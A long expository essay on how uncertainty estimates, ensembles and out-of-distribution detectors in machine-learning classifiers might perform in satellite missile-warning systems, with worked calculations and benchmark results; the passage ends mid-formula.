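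Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same positive number, *T*. This never changes which score is highest, so the labels stay the same. With only two labels, the order of the tracks from most to least doubtful also stays the same. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) finds that this kind of recalibration rarely changes the order in general. An operator who has time to check only the 40 most doubtful tracks would therefore check almost the same 40 with or without temperature scaling. This limits how much temperature scaling can improve abstention, which depends on ranking the likely errors among the most doubtful tracks.

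### Noisy evidence and missing knowledge

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the evidence itself, as when half of the faint tracks seen through cloud are rockets and half are gas flares. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a missile is of a type missing from the training data. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

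A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Suppose the archive has 1,000 tracks like the new one, and 500 of them were rockets. The best estimate of the chance that the new track is a rocket is 50%. If the archive has only two similar tracks, one of which was a rocket, the best estimate is still 50%, but the true rate is much less certain. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the 95% range for the true rate is 47% to 53% with 1,000 tracks and 9% to 91% with two.

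When clouds obscure a track, the operator needs another sensor. If the track is of a kind that is rare in the training data, developers need more examples, and until then the operator should put little trust in the percentage. Softmax at best gives 50% in both cases, and it can give a high number for the rare track because nothing in the formula lowers confidence when examples are scarce. Developers can look for this uncertainty from scarce examples, called epistemic uncertainty, by training several models and measuring how much they disagree.

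### Correcting for the base rate

Even a well-calibrated probability becomes wrong if real missiles are rarer in operation than they were in the calibration data. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and false events, because with realistic proportions it could be right more than 99.9% of the time by labelling everything "false". If they also calibrate it on equal numbers, a reported 99% probability that a track is real will be too high in operation, where missiles are much rarer.

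The correction is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Bayes' theorem gives

odds after the evidence = strength of the evidence × odds before the evidence.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely these features are for a real event than for a false one. In the calibration data, real and false events were equally common, and a confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so this ratio is 99. In operation, there is one real event for every 1,200 false ones. The odds given the evidence are therefore 99 × 1/1,200 = 0.0825, and the corrected probability is 0.0825 / 1.0825, or about 7.6%.

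The same calculation for other stated values gives the following.

| Stated probability, calibrated on equal numbers | Strength of the evidence | Corrected probability at 1 real event per 1,200 false ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 7.6% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 45% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 89% |

Near the top of the scale, small differences in stated confidence greatly change the corrected probability. When stated confidence rises from 99% to 99.99%, the corrected probability rises from 7.6% to 89%. An error too small to show up in an average such as ECE could therefore determine whether a track looks like noise or a missile.

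Temperature scaling on the balanced data can't make this correction. It leaves a stated 50% at 50%, when the right answer is 0.08%. Developers have to know the base rate and correct for it separately.

Past counts give the ratio of real to false tracks for ordinary launches, but a mass attack would change that ratio completely. At about 217 false tracks a day, a system records roughly nine in an hour. If 200 real missiles rose in the same hour, the odds that a track with a stated confidence of 99% was real would be 99 × 200/9, or about 2,200 to 1, which is a probability of 99.95%. Software that still applied the peacetime correction would show 7.6% for each such track. Crews could notice that many of these tracks had appeared at once, but a small attack would not produce such a burst. The correction also assumes that real and false events each look as they did in the calibration data and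 that only their proportions have changed.

When these assumptions hold, about 30 of every 1,000 tracks with a corrected probability of 3% will be real. Commanders can use calibrated probabilities to decide which tracks are worth an operator's time and to estimate how many missiles a given cutoff would miss. They can also combine them with other evidence. Suppose radar reports an object on the matching path, and such a report is 1,000 times as likely if a missile is there than if it is not. The odds rise from 0.0825 to 82.5, and the probability rises from 7.6% to 98.8%. This calculation works only if the two sensors do not tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, which dual phenomenology is meant to ensure.

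### High confidence far from the training data

In a large class of neural networks, confidence can rise as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

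Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region, every score is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. A straight line leading away from the center of the space eventually enters a last region and stays in it. From there, each score changes at a steady rate. Two labels almost never have exactly the same rate, so the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

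A simplified classifier with one feature, speed, shows the effect. Suppose the fastest track in its training data moves at 7 km/s, where the score for "real" is 2 points above the score for "false", giving 88% confidence. If the gap grows by one point for each additional km/s, a meteor at 20 km/s produces a gap of 15 points and a confidence of 99.99997% that the track is real. The classifier has extended a trend that was useful among slower objects.

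Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, because the gap still grows after it is divided by a fixed number. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not solve it either, because these inputs have high confidence. Some classifiers avoid this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all labels far from those examples.

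The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not cover images, whose brightness values are bounded. It might cover the speeds and altitudes in a track, unless the software rejects impossible values first. For images, the evidence comes from experiments. One network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 94.9% on new photographs from the same set. Its average confidence was still 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, for which every available label was wrong.

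Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give low confidence on images of random noise and on the most misleading variations of them. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs similar to the training images but of different kinds of objects, the average stayed at 76.4%. The method lowered confidence on images very unlike the training set but not on ones that resembled it, which is discouraging for detecting a modified missile that resembles known ones.

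### Measurements under changing conditions

Unfamiliar conditions can worsen a model's calibration even when the correct label is one it was trained on. Ovadia and colleagues showed this in a large 2019 benchmark that applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 photographs at five strengths each. Across the distorted sets, the median expected calibration error (ECE) was 12.7 points for an ordinary network and 4.9 after temperature scaling. But in the worst quarter of conditions, the error was at least 18 points even with scaling. When the task was predicting clicks on online advertisements, scaling raised the median error under shift from 9.7 points to 11.3.

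*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the recent evidence closest to satellite warning. It tested 16 image encoders, programs that turn a picture into a list of features, on four sets of satellite and aerial images. A small classifier used the features to identify the type of land or scene. On clean images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 3 and 4 points. The researchers then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

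Average accuracy fell from 84% to 15% under the heaviest cloud, which covered the whole image, and the encoders' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 32 to 82 points. A calibrated classifier would have become less confident as it became less accurate, but almost all of these became overconfident. At the middle level of cloud, where accuracy averaged 34%, 15 of the 16 encoders already had an ECE above 20 points. Motion blur had a much smaller effect.

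Temperature scaling, which Lehmann and colleagues fitted on 400 clean images for each dataset, did not fix the problem. A more elaborate statistical method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Calibration on clean images also gave almost no indication of which encoders would be best calibrated under moderate cloud. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A warning agency that chose its classifier by calibration on archived tracks could likewise pick one that is poorly calibrated in unfamiliar conditions.

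Encoders trained on satellite images were more overconfident under these conditions than those trained on everyday photographs. Their internal features also changed less when cloud or noise degraded the image. That may explain the overconfidence, since stable features tend to produce stable confidence, but the evidence is only correlational. The distortions were artificial, and identifying land from ordinary images is a different task from judging an infrared track.

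Roschewitz and colleagues studied changes that occur in practice. Their eight tasks included mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples from other hospitals and wildlife photographs from new places, and in four of the tasks the frequency of the labels changed too. They found an easy way to improve single models' calibration under shift, which was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. They added about one such picture for every ten ordinary calibration images. On several tasks, however, this worsened calibration on familiar images. A warning system that used the same method might give more accurate probabilities for strange events but less accurate ones for the thousands of routine events.

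They also found that models pretrained on large image collections were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. This fits the satellite results, because nearly all of those encoders were pretrained and the comparison was between different kinds of pretraining.

Newer correction methods reduce the error without removing it. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a small digit-reading network had an ECE of 61.9 points on photographs of house numbers, and a new method cut this to 21.5. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports lower errors for its method than for comparable ones on distorted photographs, but every method's error rose steadily as the distortion grew stronger.

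Some of these methods also need data that a warning system may not have. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that several recent corrections for shift require labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled examples from the new ones. After a new satellite launches, a warning center could collect the unlabelled examples within days, because false tracks arrive in the hundreds. But the center would have no examples of a missile that an enemy had never tested in view of the sensors until the enemy used it in an attack.

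## Disagreement among models and the problem of shared errors

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and developers treat disagreement among them as a sign of missing knowledge. Five classifiers trained on the same archive will mostly agree about a common Russian missile, because thousands of examples constrain their answers. Their answers may scatter on a track unlike anything in the archive, because the examples constrain them much less there. The method can't detect an error that every model makes, so its value depends on how often that happens.

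### How a deep ensemble works

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, usually trained by the method set out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Each network begins with random internal numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts in small steps as it works through the examples. Developers train several networks of the same design, five by default, each from a different random start and with the examples in a different order. Every network gets the whole training set, because giving each one a random sample made the results worse. The finished networks have different weights and can behave differently where examples are scarce.

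For a new input, each network produces its own probabilities, and the ensemble averages them. If five networks assign "real" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 90%, 70% and 20%, the ensemble's output is 70%. The low fifth value is a reason to look at the track again.

Averaging several networks' predictions usually improves accuracy too. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, for which every available label was wrong. The average prediction became less certain as they added networks, but the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks could similarly agree on the wrong label for a new missile if its track resembles a familiar kind of false track.

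Unlike temperature scaling, an ensemble can change which tracks rank as most doubtful. Rabanser and Papernot find that combining diverse models improves this kind of ranking more than recalibration does. An operator with time to check only 40 tracks might therefore check 40 that are more likely to be misclassified.

### Separating disagreement from doubt

A low average probability can mean that every network is unsure or that confident networks contradict one another. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, can separate the two. For a prediction that gives "real" the probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

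H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the prediction is certain. One standard measure of disagreement, which Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use alongside a simpler one based on variance, is

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

The first term is the total uncertainty of the ensemble, and the second is the uncertainty of the individual networks. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when all the networks give the same prediction. Three cases, each with five networks, show what the difference detects.

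| Probability of "real" from each network | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% from all five | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% from three, 0% from two | 60% | 0.97 bit | 0 | 0.97 bit |
| 99% from all five, but the track is false | 99% | 0.08 bit | 0.08 bit | 0 |

When all five networks give a track a 50% chance of being real, they have probably learned from many similar tracks, half of which were real, and radar would help more than another network. When three confident networks contradict the other two, the training data probably didn't determine how to classify the track. When all five give a false track a 99% chance of being real, total uncertainty and disagreement are both as low as they would be for a correct answer.

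Disagreement is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, but this is only an approximation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training inputs. It detects unfamiliarity only if the networks happen to respond differently to the input. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors, recommends treating disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete measure of abnormality.

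### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose each of five models errs on 10% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all five err on 0.1⁵ of the inputs, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors have a cause that affects all five, such as mislabelled tracks in their shared archive. That cause alone makes all five err on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the inputs, or one in 100. The other errors coincide so rarely that they barely change the total. Each model is still right 90% of the time, but unanimous errors are a thousand times as common.

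Adding more models would not help much, because the common cause would still make them all wrong in about 1 in 100 cases. Ten models with independent errors would all be wrong in only 1 in 10 billion cases.

A common cause of error weakens the disagreement signal more than it weakens a majority vote. With two labels and independent errors, at least three of the five models are wrong on 0.86% of inputs, and in nearly all of those cases at least one other model gives the right label. With the common cause, the majority is wrong on about 1.6% of inputs, less than twice as often. But all five models agree in about 61% of those cases, so an operator who checked every split vote would still miss most of the ensemble's errors.

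### Twenty-seven versions of an anti-missile program

Software engineers met this problem long before deep ensembles. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a task close to missile warning. The program, originally from an aerospace company, reads simulated radar echoes, decides whether they come from a threatening object, and if so signals the launch of an interceptor.

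Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

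Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the computers worked with limited precision. More than one programmer covered only one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification. Experience did not prevent shared mistakes either, since the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

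Voting still made the program much more reliable. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a vote among three versions cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. The data imply that the rate would have been about one in a million if the versions had failed independently, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of almost 40.

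The experiment used short programs, mostly by students with little professional experience, and the paper reporting it cautions that the result may not extend to other applications. But a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

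### Shared errors among neural networks

The networks in a deep ensemble have more in common than the students' programs did, because they share a design, a training set and a training algorithm. To test how much the networks' disagreement adds, Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and three on ImageNet. They then showed the ensembles familiar photographs and photographs that came from other collections or had artificial distortions.

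The networks disagreed more on the shifted photographs, as advocates of ensembles had reported, but the individual networks were also less certain about them. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted photographs on which single networks were equally uncertain, the disagreement was nearly the same. Disagreement therefore gave little warning of the shift beyond what the networks' own uncertainty gave. Combining networks of different designs preserved accuracy under shift no better than using a single network of similar quality.

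The shifted photographs showed the same kinds of object as the training data, so the experiments bear more directly on a known missile seen through cloud than on a new type of missile. Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles improve accuracy and uncertainty estimates, but argue that one larger network can provide the same benefits. An ensemble of four networks and a single wide network tended to improve on a smaller network for the same photographs. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on shifted ones.

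*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. It studies a simplified kind of neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer and the model is large enough to fit every training example exactly. In that setting, disagreement measures how much the prediction would be expected to change if the model were much larger, but it does not generally measure how much the training data leave unknown. The proof doesn't cover full neural networks, although it agrees with what Abe and colleagues observed.

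Other results are more favourable to ensembles. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) measures how well several methods separate familiar images from five unfamiliar collections, where a perfect score is 1. One ensemble of five networks scored between 0.879 and 0.943, while the paper's method, which needs only one trained network, scored between 0.826 and 0.907. But another five-member ensemble did worse than the paper's method on every collection. Doubling the better ensemble to ten members raised its scores by no more than 0.01, as one would expect if the members shared most of the remaining errors.

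How training starts can also affect how many errors models share. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) studied networks trained on digits, everyday photographs and satellite images. Training can end in different "basins", which are regions of possible weights where the network's error is low. Networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins. The paper also cites earlier work in which two networks that started from the same pretrained weights ended in the same basin. Pretraining tends to improve calibration under shift, but in a warning system, five classifiers built from one pretrained network could share more errors than five trained from scratch.

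Buying models from different companies may not be enough either. The best evidence comes from language models, which do a very different task from classifying tracks but have many independent developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

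The comparison with random choice somewhat overstates the problem, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. People who had never met would also tend to choose the most plausible wrong answer, so their errors are a useful baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

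In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that difference. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

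These findings also matter for software that people write with language models. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, reports that these models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again. If the models have learned the same errors, the versions could contain the same faults even though no two came from the same company.

### Designing diversity in

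Supporters of N-version programming replied that Knight and Leveson had left diversity to chance. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's best-known advocate, argued that a disciplined process with strict rules for isolating the teams would have removed most of the shared faults. In a UCLA study of six versions in six programming languages, developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

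That is some evidence for the reply, but it is a count of faults, whereas a vote fails when versions fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson point out that quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, made their versions fail together. The UCLA team had not published a test for independent failures, and the NASA study, which used a closely related development process, still found dependence. Voting among three versions in the NASA study did reduce the average failure rate from 6 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000, so the extra versions were useful even though their failures were not independent.

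Developers of neural networks can vary the data, the design or the training objective. Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of a network on separate halves of a dataset, or on satellite images taken at different wavelengths, and found that the copies could end up in different basins of the loss landscape as a result. Since networks from different basins share fewer mistakes, this supports training one track classifier on, say, brightness and another on motion. But each network then has less evidence and may make more mistakes of its own.

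A more direct method is to train the models to disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies this to satellite and aerial images. The method blurs training images and trains several small classifiers to give different predictions for them. The researchers chose blur after measuring how various distortions affected disagreement in an ordinary five-model ensemble. They don't claim that blurred images resemble the unfamiliar inputs a system will meet in use. Classifiers that learn to differ on blurred images might still all mistake a new missile for a gas flare.

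Knight and Leveson recommend the approach of hardware engineers, who look for causes that could disable several components at once and change the design to remove them. In a warning system, that would mean listing what the models share, such as labels, pretrained weights and preprocessing software, and changing the items most likely to cause joint errors. The list can't include causes that nobody has thought of.

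### What infrared and radar still share

Dual phenomenology guards against shared errors better than training several networks on one infrared track, because its sensors measure different things. Errors caused by the physics of one sensor, such as those from sunlight on a cloud or a radar echo from the moon, should therefore seldom appear in the other.

Using sensors that rely on different physics does not protect against errors in the software that combines their reports. The American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both arose downstream of the sensors, and people identified them as false because they could still check the sensors directly. A tool that merges sensor data, such as NORAD's Pathfinder, could weaken this safeguard if operators had no separate access to the original data.

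Even a rare shared fault greatly reduces the value of confirmation. A matching radar report raised one track's probability of being real from 7.6% to 98.8%, assuming that such a report is 1,000 times as likely with a missile present as without one. Suppose nearly every real missile produces a matching report, but a fault in shared software also produces one for 1 in 100 false infrared tracks. The report is then about 91 times as likely with a missile present, and the probability rises to 88% instead, so the chance that a confirmed track is false increases from about 1% to 12%.

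The people who assess the reports can also be a source of shared error. A radar crew that has already heard of an infrared detection may judge a doubtful echo differently from a crew that has heard nothing. Assessing each sensor's data separately before comparing them could reduce this effect, but it would take some of the few minutes available. It would not remove an expectation that all the crews share. Stanislav Petrov, for example, had learned to expect that an American attack would be massive.

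The satellite and radar classifiers may also lack the same knowledge. An enemy that never tests a new missile in view of the satellites may well keep it out of view of the radars too, so neither archive would contain an example. When a real rocket is harmless, like the Norwegian one in 1995, both sensors can correctly detect a rocket and still leave its purpose unknown.

Finally, the system needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports 1% of harmless events as missiles and misses 1% of real missiles, with independent errors. If a warning requires both sensors, the system falsely reports only 1 in 10,000 harmless events but misses almost 2% of missiles. If either sensor is enough, it misses only 1 in 10,000 missiles but falsely reports almost 2% of harmless events. If a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause that makes both err together,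 the lower error rate under either rule rises from 1 to about 11 in 10,000.

Other industries can often choose a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs gave different results, delaying trains but keeping them safe, and an Airbus control system that disconnected and left the aircraft to its backup procedures. A warning center has no equivalent, because treating every disagreement as an attack increases the risk of a mistaken launch, and dismissing them all as harmless increases the risk of missing a real attack.

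## Out-of-distribution detectors: how they work and how often they fail

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags any input that scores above a threshold. On photographs, the best detectors flag most inputs that are very different from the training data, but they miss many OOD inputs that resemble it. This is a serious weakness for missile warning, because a new missile would probably resemble old ones.

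Most detectors are post-hoc, so developers can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. They are meant to cover gaps in uncertainty estimates. *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions* (2022), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab, points out that most uncertainty estimates also come from data and so have the same gaps as the model.

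### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score uses the classifier's softmax confidence. If *p*ₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to label *k*, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) score is

1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ.

This score treats an input as unfamiliar when the classifier gives no label a high probability. A faint track that could be a rocket or a gas flare gets a high score, even if the archive has a thousand tracks like it. The meteor in the earlier example, which was labelled "missile" with 96.5% confidence, gets a low score.

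The energy score uses the raw scores *z*ₖ that the network produces before softmax:

−log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ).

In the same example, the clear missile has raw scores of 11, 7 and 7 and an energy of −11.04. The meteor has raw scores of 1, −3 and −3 and an energy of −1.04, so a threshold between the two energies would flag it. The method treats an input as unfamiliar if no label has a high raw score. It fails if an unfamiliar input produces a high raw score, as a very fast meteor could in a network that has learned to associate speed with missiles.

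The Mahalanobis distance ignores the final scores and uses the network's features, *h*(*x*), the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes from the input. For each label *c*, developers calculate the average features μ_c of the training examples. They also calculate a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is

min_c (*h*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ_c),

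which is the squared distance to the nearest label's average, measured in units of normal variation.

Suppose the only features are burn time and final speed, and the two vary independently. Known missiles burn for 180 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and reach 7 km/s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 km/s. A new missile burns 10 seconds longer than average and flies 0.5 km/s faster. It is two standard deviations from the average in burn time and one in speed, so its score is 2² + 1² = 5. If both features follow bell curves, about 8% of known missiles score higher than that. A threshold that accepts 95% of known missiles would therefore also accept the new one.

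A nearest-neighbour detector compares the input with individual training examples instead of averages. Its score is the distance from the input's features to those of the *k*-th closest training example,

‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₍ₖ₎)‖,

where *k* might be 20 or 50. This helps when one label covers different kinds of object. If "real" includes both very large and very small missiles, their average may describe a medium-sized missile that nobody has built. A track at that average would get the lowest possible Mahalanobis score, but its nearest-neighbour score would be high because no training example is close to it.

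Finally, developers can train a separate model to estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of the training data and use −log *p*(*x*) as the score, so an input counts as unfamiliar if it falls where training examples are sparse. In practice this method has failed in surprising ways, even though it looks like the most principled one, since low density is the definition of an unfamiliar input.

### Two measures of failure

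Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, an operator can't tell from it how many flags to expect at the threshold in use.

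The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when testers set its threshold to accept 95% of familiar ones. A lower rate is better. The name is confusing in a warning system because "positive" here means "accepted as familiar". A false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector doesn't flag, which is closer to a miss than to a false alarm. Some researchers define the terms the other way round, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

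### Near and far inputs in current benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. The table gives the AUROC of four common scores and of ASH, which suppresses some of the network's internal signals before calculating an energy score. The familiar inputs came from either CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, or ImageNet, which has 1,000.

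| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Every method did worse on near inputs than on far ones, and the gap was wider on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups. For CIFAR-10, they sorted the unfamiliar images by content, counting other objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet is too varied for that, so they put the image sets on which detectors did worst in the near group.

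No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these five on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10, so a detector's rank on one kind of data is weak evidence of its rank on another. Training on artificially altered copies of the familiar images improved detection, and one such method raised ASH's near score on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822.

Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on familiar objects shown in new ways, such as in blurred photographs or drawings, and counted these images as familiar. The near AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet fell by more than ten points, and that of maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608. In a warning system, the same weakness could cause a detector to flag many ordinary tracks when volcanic ash or a new satellite changed their appearance.

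Later benchmarks suggest that detectors are now good at catching far inputs but still poor at catching near ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) describes post-hoc detectors as highly effective on far inputs and attributes their weaker results on near inputs to overlap in features, since near inputs activate much the same ones as familiar inputs. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector that compares images with written descriptions was tested at the standard threshold and accepted 18.2% of a far set of textures, but 60.9% of a near set called NINCO.

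The hardest recent test comes from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They started with 2,597 ImageNet photographs that an earlier check had failed to match to any of the 1,000 labels. Two trained annotators examined each image, using reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third helped settle disagreements. The team kept 655 images whose subject they could name and which definitely had no correct ImageNet label. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish originally labelled an electric ray.

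Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. The best of these 168 combinations had an FPR95 of 64.4%, so it accepted almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images. On older test sets, one of the eight classifiers, paired with the best detector for each set, accepted between 1.2% and 48.2% of the images, with the lowest rate on a collection of plants. With 655 images, the sampling error is at most about four percentage points, much too small to explain the difference.

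The images are an extreme sample, though, because each had misled the people who labelled ImageNet. A random new object would probably be easier to detect. The extreme case still matters here because a state that wanted to hide a missile launch might choose something that trained observers would mistake for a known harmless event.

Mistakes in a benchmark can distort the failure rate in either direction. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that several older test sets accidentally contain familiar objects, so a detector that correctly accepts them looks worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns about near-OOD tests in which researchers relabel a class from the training data as "unfamiliar", because the score then partly measures this contamination instead of the detector's quality. A missile-warning test could have the same flaw if developers used an old missile as the "new"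 one but forgot to remove its tracks from the training archive.

### Radar and satellite images

Public evidence on military sensors is much thinner. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) used MSTAR, a database of radar images of military targets. The researchers trained a network on five types of target and treated the rest as unknown. Under some conditions, the confidence scores of known and unknown targets overlapped so much that even the best threshold separated them poorly. The paper calls softmax values unreliable for telling the two apart and adds that good results with one set of unknown targets do not guarantee good results with another.

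*Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023) tested detection on satellite and aerial photographs, dividing a single collection into familiar and unfamiliar types of scene. This design is sensible because a detector can't succeed just by recognising that the unfamiliar images came from a different collection. However, the scenes are civilian, and a still photograph of the ground has little in common with the moving point of infrared light that a missile-warning satellite has to detect.

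There seem to be no published failure rates for out-of-distribution detectors on infrared missile tracks, which is unsurprising because the tracks are secret. A track has far fewer measurements than a photograph. This could make detection easier, because there are fewer irrelevant details to deal with, or harder, because a new missile has fewer ways to look different from known ones.

In military use, an enemy may also try to fool the detector. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that deliberate attacks can easily defeat existing detectors. An enemy that learned how a detector worked might alter a missile's flight to keep the detector's score below the threshold, or launch harmless objects that set off flags until the operators stopped paying attention.

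### From a benchmark score to flags per month

A warning center would find it difficult to choose a threshold because it handles so many events. According to published figures, the American infrared system records about 6,500 potential missile events a month, nearly all of them false tracks of familiar kinds. At the standard threshold, a detector accepts 95% of familiar events and flags the other 5%, so it would raise about 325 needless flags a month, or 11 a day.

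Estimating how many unfamiliar events the same threshold would catch requires an assumption about the scores. The simplest is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs both have scores that follow bell curves of equal width. Let the familiar scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the unfamiliar scores have an average of *d* and the same standard deviation. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2) and share caught = Φ(*d* − *t*),

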